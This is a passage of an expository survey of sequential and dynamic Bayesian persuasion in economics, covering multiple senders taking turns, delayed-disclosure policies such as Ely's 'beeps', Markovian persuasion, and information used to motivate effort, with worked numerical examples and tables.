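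The last sender removes every corner that he would rather split. Then each earlier sender in turn, back to the first, removes any remaining corner that he would rather split among the others. Li and Norman call the corners left at the end stable beliefs. In the courtroom example, the attorney keeps 0.5, where the judge acquits, but the prosecutor removes it because full disclosure from there would lead to conviction half the time. Only 0 and 1 remain, so the first sender has to split the prior between them.

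Beliefs that are certain of one state always survive, so the list is never empty and an equilibrium exists. Li and Norman show that the equilibrium outcome, meaning how often each action occurs in each state, is unique except for knife-edge payoffs. Ties cause the exceptions, because a receiver who is indifferent between two actions could threaten to break the tie against whichever sender speaks first, and so keep both senders quiet.

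They show that for every subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which each player's plan is best from every point in the game onward), there is another with the same outcome in which only the first sender discloses anything. He publishes at once everything that all the senders together would have published. A later sender adds nothing, because any further disclosure he could make now was also open to him in the original equilibrium, where he did not want it. The later senders still matter, because they limit what the first one can withhold. The first sender therefore solves a single sender's problem with extra constraints, which play the same role as obedience.

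Wu calls an equilibrium silent if at most one sender provides information. In his model, senders see the results of earlier experiments, and the receiver may have infinitely many actions. The published version, *Sequential Bayesian persuasion* (2023), proves that a silent equilibrium always exists. It also shows that, with two senders and finitely many actions, every equilibrium outcome can be reached by a silent equilibrium, except when payoffs are knife-edge. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), Wu also gives an example of an outcome that no silent equilibrium can reach.

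### Who speaks, and in what order

The order of moves made no difference in the courtroom, but it matters a great deal in an example by Li and Norman. The two senders are here called the economist and the engineer. There are two states and four actions, and the receiver's best action changes when her belief passes 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Working alone, the economist would split any belief above 1/2 between 1/2 and 1. The engineer would split any belief below 2/3 between 0 and 2/3, and any higher belief between 2/3 and 1. If the prior is 0.8, the results are as follows.

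| who speaks | receiver's final belief | chance that she learns the state |
|---|---|---|
| economist alone | 1/2 or 1 | 0.6 |
| economist, then engineer | 2/3 or 1 | 0.4 |
| engineer, then economist | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| both at once | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Adding the engineer at the end reduces what the receiver learns. The economist can no longer leave her with a belief of 1/2, because the engineer would split it between 0 and 2/3, so the economist induces beliefs of 2/3 and 1 instead. If the engineer goes first, the economist will afterwards split any uncertain belief in a way that gives the engineer his lowest payoff, so the engineer reveals everything.

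Li and Norman prove that adding a sender who speaks before all the others cannot make the outcome less informative, because he can only remove beliefs from the list. They use the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if every decision maker would do at least as well with it, whatever her payoffs. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way, but with two states the equilibria can be, and the new first speaker always leaves the receiver at least as well informed. A sender added anywhere else in the order can make the outcome more or less informative.

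Speaking more than once rarely helps a sender. Li and Norman motivate their model with the lawsuit of Students for Fair Admissions against Harvard, in which each side hired an economist to analyse the same admissions data and the two economists rebutted each other's reports. In the model, only a sender's last turn affects which beliefs are stable, because he can say then whatever he could have said earlier. They conclude that the value of repeated rebuttal must come from something the model leaves out, such as private information or a limit on how much one argument can convey.

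The one exception is that with three or more states, an extra turn at the start can be valuable, because the first sender chooses among the splits that the stable beliefs allow. In Li and Norman's example, three states are equally likely. The stable beliefs are certainty about any one state, an even chance between states 1 and 2, and an even chance between states 2 and 3. One sender wants the receiver to be unsure between 2 and 3, and the other wants her to be unsure between 1 and 2. Whoever goes first gets the belief he wants with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 2/3, and the other gets an average of −1/3.

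A receiver who can choose her experts has a simpler way to get the truth. She can choose them so that, at every corner belief where she is still uncertain, at least one expert would prefer full disclosure to leaving her there. Every equilibrium is then fully revealing, whatever order the experts speak in.

### Speaking at once

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica study senders who choose their experiments simultaneously, where each can correlate his experiment with the others' in any way. A belief can then occur in equilibrium only if no sender would gain from splitting it further. In the example above, the economist would split a belief of 2/3 and the engineer would split beliefs of 1/3 and 1/2, so only certainty can occur in equilibrium.

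When senders take turns, more beliefs can be final in equilibrium than when they move simultaneously. An early sender may decide not to split a belief because later senders could reveal more and undo his gain. Li and Norman show that no simultaneous equilibrium is less informative than the sequential one. With two states, every simultaneous equilibrium is at least as informative as the sequential one, and the last sender prefers taking turns.

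The comparison requires that senders can correlate their experiments freely and do not randomize between them. Norman argues in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* that both conditions, along with simultaneous moves, are also needed for Gentzkow and Kamenica's result that extra senders never reduce the information revealed. Li and Norman mention examples in which one condition fails and senders reveal more by taking turns.

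Another doubt is whether senders who speak at once would reveal everything. If one sender discloses the whole truth, nothing the others do can change the outcome, so full disclosure by everyone is an equilibrium even if they would all rather keep quiet. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) study senders who choose which facts to disclose. They find that when all senders have the same choices, only the equilibrium the senders like best survives the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. This doubt applies less to opposed senders such as the prosecutor and the attorney, who have no equilibrium that both prefer.

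### Taking turns with no last word

In these models, one designer always moves last. *Long information design* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2022) studies designers who take turns, with or without a deadline. For the prosecutor and the attorney, removing the deadline doesn't change the result. Let v(μ) be the prosecutor's chance of winning from belief μ when either side can always add more evidence. The prosecutor can split any belief, so v must be concave, and the attorney can do the same, which means v must also be convex. It is therefore a straight line from 0 to 1, as under full disclosure.

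A deadline can matter a great deal if each side controls evidence about a different fact. Suppose a buyer is choosing between product A, which is good with probability 0.3, and product B, which is good with probability 0.6. Each seller can test only his own product. The buyer picks the product more likely to be good and tosses a coin to break ties.

If A's seller has one turn and B's seller then has the last one, A's seller reveals everything. If he only raised the buyer's belief in A to 0.8, B's seller could split the buyer's belief in B, which starts at 0.6, between 0 and just above 0.8, and would win about three times in four. B's seller can overtake A unless A is certain to be good, so when A turns out to be good, B's seller has to reveal everything too. The buyer ends up with a good product 72% of the time, and A sells 21% of the time.

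Without a deadline, A's seller sends a signal that moves the buyer's belief that A is good from 0.3 to either 0 or 0.6, with equal probability, and both sellers then stop. Neither discloses more to get ahead, because the other could always reply and draw level again. A's seller wins 25% of the time by aiming for 0.6 and stopping there, but would win 23% if he aimed for 0.8 and only drew level from then on. The buyer gets a good product 60% of the time, the same as if she had just bought B.

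### Tests the sender does not choose

The order of signals can also matter to a single sender facing a Bayesian receiver if the sender does not control every signal. For example, drug trials run in phases, and a regulator may prescribe some of the phases. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021), the state has two possible values, and the result of each phase determines which experiment comes next. Some experiments are fixed in advance, and the sender designs the others before anything is known about the state. The receiver sees every result and then acts.

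Suppose the law requires a forensic test that is right 90% of the time, and the prosecutor can add one investigation of his own. Without the required test, he would convict 60% of defendants.

If the required test comes first, it is positive 34% of the time. A positive result raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to 0.79, and the prosecutor stops investigating. A negative result lowers her belief to about 0.045, and the prosecutor's best investigation after that leads to a conviction 9% of the time. Overall, he obtains a conviction 40% of the time.

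If the required test comes last, the prosecutor must plan his investigation around it. A judge who believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.1 before the test will convict after a positive result, and one who starts at 0.9 will convict even after a negative one. The prosecutor's best investigation splits the prior of 0.3 between these two beliefs, reaching 0.9 a quarter of the time, and the judge convicts 38.5% of the time. Without the test, the prosecutor would never raise the judge's belief above 0.5. Here he raises it to 0.9, though he can do so less often, so that the judge will still convict after a negative result.

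The judge rules correctly 90% of the time in both orders, as she would with the required test alone, so the prosecutor's own evidence still doesn't help her. She would require the test if she could, because without it she is right only 70% of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* also considers games in which the receiver moves first and chooses some of the fixed experiments.

A required test does not always hurt the sender. If the test came first and were right only 70% of the time, the judge's belief in guilt would move to 0.5 or about 0.155, and the prosecutor could still get a conviction 60% of the time. His best expected payoff is 2μ at any belief μ up to 0.5. Because this payoff is linear, a test that keeps the belief within that range does not lower it on average.

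The sender may instead choose experiments from a limited menu. In *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023), he makes up for this limit by running as many experiments as he likes, choosing each in light of earlier results. He gets nothing unless he eventually stops and lets the receiver act.

### A receiver who underreacts

Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, give a single sender complete freedom over his signals and change the receiver instead. Their running example is a conservative receiver, who moves only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes:

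new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × Bayesian belief.

She then treats the new belief as her prior for the next signal. Experiments often find underreaction of this kind.

A conservative judge with α = 1/2 and a prior of 0.25 reaches a belief of 0.5 after one signal only if that signal would bring a Bayesian with the same prior to 0.75. The prosecutor's best single signal gets her to convict a third of the time, compared with half the time for a Bayesian judge. When the signal shows that the defendant is innocent, a Bayesian judge would be certain of it, and no further signal could change her mind. The conservative judge still gives guilt a probability of 0.125, so the prosecutor can try again, even though he now knows that the defendant is innocent.

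Suppose the prosecutor orders a second test that comes out positive for all of the guilty and 1 in 49 of the innocent. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise the judge's belief in guilt from 0.125 to 0.875. She moves only halfway, to 0.5, and convicts. The overall chance of conviction rises from 33.3% to 34.7%. Further tests can raise it more, but Azrieli and Das show that it can never exceed 62.5%. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt is on average no higher than the prior of 0.25, so at most half of the innocent can face a belief of 0.5 or above.

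Their general result for two actions covers receivers who never rule out any state but whom repeated evidence eventually convinces. The sender gains from a sequence of signals in every such problem if and only if the receiver's prior always lies within the range spanned by the beliefs that a signal might leave her with. When this condition holds, some message must leave her unpersuaded, and the sender can then send another signal. When it fails, there is a problem in which one signal always persuades her, so the sender gains nothing from sending more.

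A sequence also helps a sender who wants the receiver's belief in some state to be as high as possible. One signal cannot change a conservative receiver's average belief, but two can. With a prior of 0.5 and α = 1/2, the sender can begin by revealing the state. If it is unfavourable, he stops, which leaves her belief at 0.25. If it is favourable, he repeats the proof until she is nearly certain. Her average belief approaches 0.625. Azrieli and Das found a strategy that approaches 0.635 and proved that no strategy can exceed 0.75, but they do not know the optimum. Concavification no longer works, because the same evidence in a different order can leave her with a different belief.

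Repetition can also help the receiver. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and acts only once she is at least two-thirds sure. If α is above 2/3, even conclusive proof will not make her sure enough the first time, so a well-meaning sender has to repeat it.

All these gains depend on the receiver distorting each signal as it arrives. If she combined all the evidence correctly and distorted only the final result, a sequence would be worth no more than a single signal. If every step pulled her back towards her original prior, gains would be harder to get. The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Azrieli and Das cite a 2025 experiment by Sarnoff in which many subjects' latest beliefs were not enough to predict their next update.

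Work by Kobayashi and by Yang and Yang identifies the updating rules under which sending signals in sequence never helps the sender in any problem. The key property is divisibility, which means the receiver reaches the same belief whether the evidence arrives together or in pieces. At the other extreme, Levy and colleagues (2022) study correlation neglect, in which the receiver treats related signals as if they were independent. By sending many correlated signals, the sender can lead her to almost any belief he wants in each state, and so get his favourite outcome.

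## A changing state and a receiver who looks only at the present

If the state can change, even a Bayesian receiver's belief drifts while the sender is silent, and the sender must plan for this. The simplest case has a short-sighted receiver, who acts at each moment on her current belief and ignores what she may learn later.

### The delayed beep

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) introduced the best-known example. A worker cannot see her inbox, where emails arrive at random, one an hour on average. She stops working to check it once she thinks the probability that an email is waiting is above 1/2. The sender sees the inbox, wants her to work for as long as possible, and decides when her computer beeps.

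Suppose a worker receives emails at an average rate of one per hour, and she stops working once she thinks the probability that one has arrived is above 1/2. If her computer never beeps, the probability that an email has arrived within t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which passes 1/2 after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 hours, so she stops then. If it beeps as soon as an email arrives, she knows from the silence that her inbox is empty, so she works until the first email, which takes an hour on average.

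The sender does better by beeping 0.69 hours after the first email. The worker learns nothing for the first 0.69 hours, and her belief that an email has arrived climbs to 1/2. After that, as long as she hears no beep, she knows that no email had arrived as of 0.69 hours earlier. The probability that one has arrived since is exactly 1/2, so her belief stays at the threshold until the beep, and she works for 1.69 hours on average.

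A sender could also have each email set off a beep with probability z. While the worker hears no beep, her suspicion that an email has arrived then grows more slowly, and she stops at the first beep or after 0.69/(1 − z) hours, whichever comes first. From the formula in Ely's online appendix to *Beeps* (2016), her average working time is (1 − 2^(−z/(1 − z)))/z hours, which is greatest when z is about 0.79.

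| policy | her belief while she hears nothing | average hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| no beeps | passes 1/2 after 0.69 hours | 0.69 |
| beep at once | stays at 0 | 1 |
| beep for 79% of emails | passes 1/2 after 3.3 hours | 1.17 |
| beep 0.69 hours late | reaches 1/2 after 0.69 hours and stays there | 1.69 |

No policy is better for the sender than the delayed beep. Under any policy, the worker's average belief at each date must equal the true probability that an email has arrived, which is 0.63 after one hour. By the same calculation as for the prosecutor and the judge, the best single message at a belief of 0.63 would keep her working with probability 0.74. Under the delayed beep, she is still working after one hour if no email arrived in the first 0.31 hours, which also has probability 0.74. The two probabilities are equal at all other dates too, so the delay gives the sender the best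 single-message payoff at every date, and he would choose it however impatient he was.

Instead of using a lag, the sender could stay silent for 0.69 hours and then, whenever an email is waiting, beep at random at a rate of twice an hour. Continued silence would again hold the receiver's belief at exactly 1/2, and she would work for the same 1.69 hours on average.

With two workers, the sender can keep at least one of them at her desk even longer. Ely constructs the schedule in an example where a bank wants to delay the moment when both of its depositors have run. Applied to the emails, it gives the first worker the usual delayed beep. The second hears a beep at once if the first email comes after 0.69 hours. If the email comes earlier, she hears the beep later, and the earlier the email, the longer she waits. Each worker's belief stays at 1/2 while she hears nothing, but one tends to stop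 late when the other stops early. The last to stop works for 2.10 hours on average.

### An equation for the sender's value

Renault, Solan and Vieille, working independently of Ely, studied a more general problem in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (2018). An investor decides in each round whether to invest, and an adviser, the sender, earns a fee whenever she does. The state follows a Markov chain, so its chances of changing depend only on its current value. The investor invests if her expected payoff from that round is at least zero. Renault and colleagues justify her short-sightedness by assuming that a new investor arrives each round or that there are very many investors.

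Let u(q) be the sender's payoff in a round when the receiver holds belief q, and φ(q) the belief to which q drifts by the next round if she hears nothing. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the sender's patience. His value V satisfies

V(p) = max E[(1 − δ) u(q) + δ V(φ(q))],

where the maximum runs over all splits of the current belief p into posteriors q. The right-hand side is a single-message problem in which the payoff from each belief includes what that belief will be worth tomorrow. V is therefore the concavification of (1 − δ)u(q) + δV(φ(q)). It appears on both sides, but a computer can start from any guess and apply the formula repeatedly until the answer stops changing.

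Because the receiver ignores the future, promises about later signals do not affect her current action. A sender who can commit only to the current period's signal therefore does as well as one who can commit to a full signaling policy in advance.

Some simple results from the static theory still hold. Ely shows that the sender should reveal the state in every period if u is convex and reveal nothing if u is concave. Because the drift φ is linear in the belief, the continuation value is convex when u is convex and concave when u is concave. If the best policy changed from year to year, the lobby that funds studies for a politician would still choose between full disclosure and silence.

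V is always concave, because the sender can split any belief and then follow the best policy from whichever belief results. Renault and colleagues draw two conclusions:

- The sender should say nothing while the receiver is already investing. News cannot raise his fee today, and he can release it tomorrow if it is still useful.
- When she is not investing, he needs at most two posteriors. Merging messages that lead to the same action leaves her chance of investing today unchanged, as it did for the prosecutor, and by concavity the sender's future value cannot fall.

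### The greedy policy

To get the investor to act today, a sender may have to reveal information that he could have used tomorrow. The greedy policy ignores this tradeoff. It reveals nothing when she would invest without learning more. Otherwise, it maximises the chance that she invests now and reveals only as much as that requires. The policy can be applied without knowing the sender's patience or how the state changes.

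Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal whenever there are two states. How the policy works depends on the direction of the drift.

Suppose first that the drift works against the sender. Good markets turn bad at a rate of 1 a month, bad ones turn good at a rate of 0.25 a month, and the investor needs a probability of at least 1/2 that the market is good. In the long run markets are good only 20% of the time, so an investor who hears nothing eventually stops investing permanently. Under the greedy policy her belief is always 0 or 1/2. When it is 0, the sender announces every recovery and makes false announcements equally often, so she hears an announcement after two months on average. She then invests at a belief of 1/2 until the sender tells her that the market is bad, after 1.33 months on average. She invests 40% of the time, compared with 20% under full disclosure.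 As with the delayed beep, the sender gets the best single-message payoff at every date.

Now suppose the drift helps the sender, because markets are good 70% of the time in the long run and the investor's belief that the market is good closes the gap to 0.7 at a rate of 1 a month. Once her belief reaches 1/2, she will keep investing forever even if the sender says nothing more. The sender's only problem is to get her there quickly from a lower belief. If she starts out certain that the market is bad and the sender stays silent, her belief takes 1.25 months to reach 1/2. If the sender instead keeps splitting her belief between 0 and 1/2, it takes 0.71 months on average.

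### Where the greedy policy fails

With three states, the greedy policy can use up good news too early. In Renault and colleagues' counterexample, the investor invests at the same beliefs as someone who gains 99 from a good venture, loses 1 on a weak one and loses 99 on a disastrous one. In each round a good or disastrous venture becomes weak with probability 1/2, and a weak one stays weak. She initially believes the venture is good with probability 2% and disastrous with probability 98%.

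The greedy sender pools all the good ventures with an equal number of disastrous ones, and the receiver invests with probability 4%. In the other 96% of cases, she knows that the venture is disastrous and can only become weak, so she never invests. The sender's average discounted payoff is therefore at most 0.04.

If he says nothing in the first round, the probabilities become 1% good, 50% weak and 49% disastrous. He has lost half of the good ventures, but he can now pool each remaining one with 99 weak ventures instead of a single disastrous one. About half of the remaining good ventures are enough to pool with all the weak ones, so the investor invests with probability at least 50.5% in the second round. With δ = 0.5, that round alone is worth 0.126, more than three times what the greedy policy can earn in total.

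When the greedy policy is not optimal, the failure is usually temporary. Renault and colleagues study chains in which the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it from a fixed distribution, which is also the chain's long-run distribution. If the investor's initial belief equals that distribution, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states. From any other initial belief, there is an optimal policy that becomes greedy after some finite time. With three states, the greedy policy can fail to be optimal only if two of them are bad for the investor and the milder one is so common in the long run that gains in the good state cannot offset its losses.

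The greedy policy can also be suboptimal when there is a third action, even with two states. In an example in Ely's appendix, the worker produces 5/4 an hour when she is certain that the inbox is empty, 1 when her belief that an email has arrived is positive but at most 1/2, and 0 when it is above 1/2. The greedy policy would keep splitting her belief between 0 and 1/2. Under Ely's optimal policy, the sender splits it between 0 and a target below 1/2, stays silent until it rises to 1/2, and then uses the delayed beep. If the sender discounts the future at a rate of 1 an hour, the target is 0.27. The worker is certain that the inbox is empty for 16 minutes on average, then hears nothing for 23 minutes, and then keeps working with her belief at 1/2.

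*Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) explains this pattern and extends it to any finite number of actions. It assumes the sender wants the belief to be high and gains less from each further step up. Splitting a belief between two levels, instead of letting it slide from one to the other, gives the sender a share of the higher payoff throughout and completes the move sooner, as in the example with 0.71 and 1.25 months. When the belief is drifting up, both effects help him, so the myopic split is optimal. When it is drifting down, the faster move hurts him. He stays silent if the belief is only just above the point where the receiver would switch to a worse action, because he loses little by doing so. He splits if it is just below the point where she would switch to a better one. Periods of silence and periods of messages can then alternate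 several times as the belief falls.

More states can also change the length of the delay. Ely considers a worker who checks her inbox once the chance that at least two emails are waiting passes 1/2. The sender again beeps with a delay, now after the second email arrives. If emails arrive at a rate of one an hour, the delay starts at 1.68 hours and shrinks towards 0.69. It shrinks because the longer the worker hears no beep, the more likely it is that one email is already waiting, and the sooner the chance of a second would reach 1/2.

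### What patience is worth

Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that the sender's value, measured as an average payoff per round, never rises as he becomes more patient if the receiver's initial belief is a long-run distribution of the chain. This may seem surprising, since a patient sender can hold information back for later. The theorem covers any finite number of states and any payoffs.

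In the market that is good 20% of the time, the value starting from a belief of 0.2 is 0.4 however patient the sender is. In other cases, the value falls as the sender becomes more patient. Suppose good and bad days alternate, the receiver initially thinks today is equally likely to be either, and she acts only if she is at least 75% sure that the day is good. A sender who cares only about today gets her to act with probability 2/3. But whatever she learns about today, she also learns about tomorrow. Once her belief settles, she acts on at most every second day, so a very patient sender gets her to act only about half the time.

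Shaiderman's proof adds an imaginary adversary who can erase the receiver's memory. After each erasure, her belief returns to the long-run distribution and the sender starts over. There is also a short argument from the concavity of V. A patient sender's payoff is a weighted average of what a less patient sender would earn from the same policy if he began counting payoffs today, tomorrow and so on. At each of these dates, the receiver's average belief is the long-run distribution. By concavity, the less patient sender cannot expect more from that date on than his value at that distribution, so the patient sender's payoff cannot exceed that value either.

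The sender's payoff here depends on the investor's starting belief. Suppose the investor knows at the start whether the market is good, which it is with probability 0.2. Averaged over the two cases, a sender who cares only about today gets 0.2, while a very patient one gets close to 0.4, because the investor's knowledge goes out of date and the sender's does not. Ehud Lehrer and Shaiderman proved earlier that, in any chain that can get from each state to every other, this average never falls as the sender becomes more patient. If the chain also has no fixed cycle, the effect of the starting belief shrinks to zero as the sender's patience grows. Shaiderman bounds this effect by a multiple of (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)).

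### A receiver who looks ahead

Ely's worker stops at the same belief whatever she expects to hear next. Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020), in *Dynamic Information Design*, point out that this would be a mistake for someone who minimises her total loss over time. Their receiver wants to detect when the state switches permanently from good to bad. Her loss is 1 for a false alarm and c for each period of delay. The sender sees the state, commits to a full policy in advance, and wants her to declare the change as late as possible.

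Suppose the state starts good, turns bad with probability 0.1 in each period, c is 0.2 and there are 20 periods. Without information, the receiver declares in period 5, when the chance that the state is bad is 34%, so the sender gets four periods of waiting. If he discloses the change as soon as it happens, he gets 8.8 on average.

Farhadi and Teneketzis prove that the best policy has a threshold date. Before that date, the sender reveals nothing. On that date, he recommends waiting if the state is good. If it is bad, he recommends waiting with some probability and otherwise admits the change. After that date, he tells the truth. In the example, the threshold is period 11, when he conceals a bad state with probability 0.54, and the receiver waits for 12.6 periods on average.

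The receiver is willing to wait because she will learn the truth later. Even in period 10, when she thinks the state is bad with probability 61%, she does not act. Her temptation to declare in period 5 limits how much the sender can conceal. Declaring then would give her an expected loss of 0.656, the probability of a false alarm, and the delays she expects from waiting give her the same expected loss. If the sender concealed any more, she would declare immediately.

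The sender conceals bad states early because the receiver ignores past losses when she decides whether to continue. Hiding a bad state in period 3 reduces her willingness to wait only in periods up to 3. Hiding one in period 15 reduces it in every period up to 15, whereas honesty in period 15 rewards her for waiting until then.

Unlike Ely's sender, this one needs full commitment, because in period 12 he would prefer to keep concealing. A receiver who expected him to stay silent would declare in period 5, so he promises her information later as a reward for waiting. A sender can also use promised information to reward effort.

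## Information as a reward for effort

In Farhadi and Teneketzis's model, the receiver waits because the sender has promised to be honest later. An employer who cannot offer more pay can use the same kind of promise to get more work. In this section, the receiver looks ahead and the sender can commit to his whole future policy.

### A task of unknown length

In *Moving the Goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) study a receiver who works on a task without knowing how many hours it takes. The sender knows, and wants her to work for as long as possible. She can quit at any time and gets a fixed reward if she has put in enough hours by then, but she cannot tell on her own whether she has.

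Suppose a worker receives a reward of 5 for finishing a task, and each hour of work costs her 1. An easy task takes 2 hours and a hard one takes 6, so she gains 3 from an easy task and loses 1 on a hard one. If the sender tells her at the start that the task is hard, she refuses it. If he tells her after an hour, the hour she has already worked no longer affects her choice. The remaining five hours would cost her exactly the reward of 5, so she is indifferent between finishing and quitting, and she finishes.

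The sender can get even more work from her by waiting longer to reveal whether the task is easy or hard. Suppose the two are equally likely. Without any information, she works 2 hours and stops, for an average payoff of 0.5. If the sender tells her after an hour, she works 2 hours on an easy task and 6 on a hard one, an average of 4 hours. If he waits until hour 3, she works 3 hours on an easy task, one more than it needs, and the average rises to 4.5 hours.

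She is tempted to leave at hour 2, when stopping would give her 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. If she stays, she is sure to get 5 but must work one more hour if the task is easy and four if it is hard, so she also expects 2.5 after subtracting this effort. She would leave if the date were any later.

No policy can make the receiver work more than 4.5 hours on average. Her expected payoff plus her expected hours of work equals 5 times the probability that she finishes, so the sum is at most 5, and she can secure an expected payoff of 0.5 by ignoring the sender.

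A pessimist may need some news before she starts. If the sender promises to tell her the truth at hour 2, she expects 3 from an easy task and −1 from a hard one, so she starts only if the chance of a hard task is at most 3/4. Suppose the chance is 0.9, so that 90 out of 100 tasks are hard. The sender must then tell her immediately that the task is hard in 60 of those 90 cases. Of the 40 remaining tasks, 30 are hard, so she puts the chance of a hard task at exactly 3/4 and starts. At hour 2 he tells her which kind she has. She stops if it is easy and finishes if it is hard, because only four hours remain.

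| chance that the task is hard | hours with the best single message at the start | hours with the best policy over time | what the sender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | stays silent until hour 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 5 | stays silent until hour 2⅔ |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | announces two-thirds of hard tasks at once, and the rest at hour 2 |

The title of the paper refers to the second announcement, which moves the finishing line from 2 hours to 6. The receiver knew this might happen but accepted the risk because the sender had left her just optimistic enough at the start.

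The example matches Ely and Szydlowski's model with two levels of difficulty, except that their players discount the future. If the receiver discounts at 5% an hour, a reward of 5 is worth at most 4.46 more hours of work, so the sender has to withhold the bad news for at least an hour and a half. The example also depends on the hard task becoming worth finishing before she would have finished an easy one. If the hard task took 8 hours, six would remain at hour 2. She would then do best to stop whichever task she had, and no promise of information could keep her working. With more than two levels of difficulty, the sender in Ely and Szydlowski's model discloses information more often.

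### A task of unknown value

Releasing information gradually is much less certain to help when the receiver knows how the work is going but not what it is worth. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) gives the example of a postdoctoral researcher whose supervisor knows better than she does how much a breakthrough would help her career. The project ends at a random date that both observe, so the supervisor cannot keep her working on a finished task.

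Suppose the average project takes a year and work costs the researcher 2.2 a year. Completing a good project brings her 3.3, and completing a bad one brings her 1.1. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, working until completion is worth 1 on a good project and −1 on a bad one. She is willing to work if the probability that the project is good is at least 1/2, but her prior is 0.3.

With a single message, the supervisor is in the same position as the prosecutor. He encourages her on every good project and on 3/7 of the bad ones, and she works on those until they are done because she learns nothing about quality as time passes. Alternatively, he can say nothing for 0.51 years and then reveal whether the project is good. She then works on every bad project for that time and drops it if it is still unfinished. Her expected cost of effort on bad projects is the same as if she worked on 3/7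 of them to the end, so she is willing to start under either policy. She completes every good project under both.

Therefore, only the bad projects matter for the supervisor's choice. The table shows his payoff from these projects as a share of what he would get if she always completed them.

| supervisor's discount rate | one message at the start | truth after 0.51 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
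| 10% (same as hers) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Delaying disclosure gets the sender more work early and less later, so it helps him only if he is less patient than the receiver. Liu proves that their relative patience determines the best policy, even when the sender can disclose information many times. If the sender is at least as patient as the receiver, one message at the start is optimal. If he is less patient, he should wait as long as she will tolerate and then reveal everything. In Liu's explanation, each policy amounts to a lottery over the date when the receiver abandons a bad project. With exponential discounting, the sender dislikes gambles over that date and the receiver likes them, and the one with the higher discount rate has the stronger preference. Economists usually assume that an employer is the more patient of the two, in which case a single message is enough.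 Liu's counterexample is a supervisor who has just hired the researcher and will soon face a promotion review.

That result assumes that good and bad projects take equally long on average. It also holds if good projects take longer, because a researcher who has not finished then grows more confident. If good projects finish sooner, every month without success discourages her, and spreading out information helps the sender however patient he is.

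For example, suppose good projects finish at a rate of 1.5 a year and bad ones at 0.5, the reward for finishing is 3 for a good project and 1 for a bad one, and work costs 2.5 a year. She then expects to gain 2 a year from working on a good project and to lose 2 a year on a bad one, so on her own she would quit when her belief that the project is good fell to 1/2. If she starts with a belief of 0.8, she quits after 1.39 years if the project has not finished by then.

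A sender who is at least as patient as the researcher says nothing for those 1.39 years. After that, if the project is bad, he reveals this at a random time, at a rate of once a year, which is the difference between the two completion rates. His silence then raises her belief that the project is good exactly as much as the lack of completion lowers it, so her belief stays at 1/2. The random beeps that kept Ely's worker at her desk hold the worker's belief at the threshold in the same way. If the researcher's belief starts below 1/2, the sender must first send a message that either raises it to 1/2 or reveals that the project is bad. A sender less patient than the researcher still prefers to wait as long as possible and then reveal everything at once.

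### Feedback when the worker also earns money

In both models, the reward for finishing is fixed. In *Dynamic Evaluation Design* (2021), Alex Smolin lets it depend on the information the sender releases. A firm hires a worker of unknown productivity and decides how to evaluate her over time. Her wage rises with her expected productivity according to a given formula, the firm keeps the rest of what she produces, and she can quit at any time.

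An evaluation changes both what a worker believes and what she earns. Smolin shows that in a broad class of cases the wage of a worker who stays rises steadily with her tenure. For example, this can happen if half the workers are productive at first and each year the firm tells a third of the remaining unproductive ones the truth, after which they quit. The firm keeps the others by giving only bad news, and giving it rarely, so those who hear nothing conclude that they are more likely to be productive. The probability that they are productive rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one year and to 0.69 after two, and their wage rises with it.

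Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, let the sender choose pay and feedback together. The worker's effort is hidden, so she can pause and restart unnoticed. Her work can produce one success, which only the sender sees. He promises a reward that depends on the date of the success, pays it at the end so that the payment doesn't reveal the success early, and decides what to tell her in the meantime. He values her work even after she succeeds, as a law firm values the billable hours of a junior lawyer who has already shown she could be a partner.

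A worker who knows she has succeeded stops, because she has nothing more to earn. If the sender doesn't tell her, she keeps working but is harder to motivate, because she suspects that further effort is pointless. Suppose a year of work is worth 1 to the sender and reduces the worker's payoff by 0.2, success comes at a rate of once a year, and the deadline is too distant to matter.

| feedback | reward for a success | average years of work | average pay | sender's gain |
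|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate throughout | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| none, ending after 1.61 years | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| none for 1.39 years, then immediate | 0.80, later 0.20 | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Ely and colleagues prove that the best policy has at most two phases, silence followed by full transparency, when the success rate is constant or falls with time spent working and a further technical condition holds. With a constant success rate λ and a cost of c, the silence lasts ln((1 − c)/c)/λ. There is no silent phase when c is 1/2 or more, because the extra work is then not worth the extra pay.

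The silence comes first because the worker can pause. After 1.39 years without feedback, there is a 75% chance that she has already succeeded. More work helps her only in the other 25% of cases, so she needs a reward of 0.2/0.25 = 0.80 to continue. If the reward for an early success were lower, she would rest at first and work later for the higher reward. The reward at the end of the silence therefore sets the reward for every date before it. A silence later in the relationship would also raise the rewards for all the dates before it began, which a silence at the start avoids.

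If a worker who paused could never return, this problem would not arise. The sender would stay silent throughout, pay a reward that rose with time and just covered her costs, and keep the whole gain from her work.

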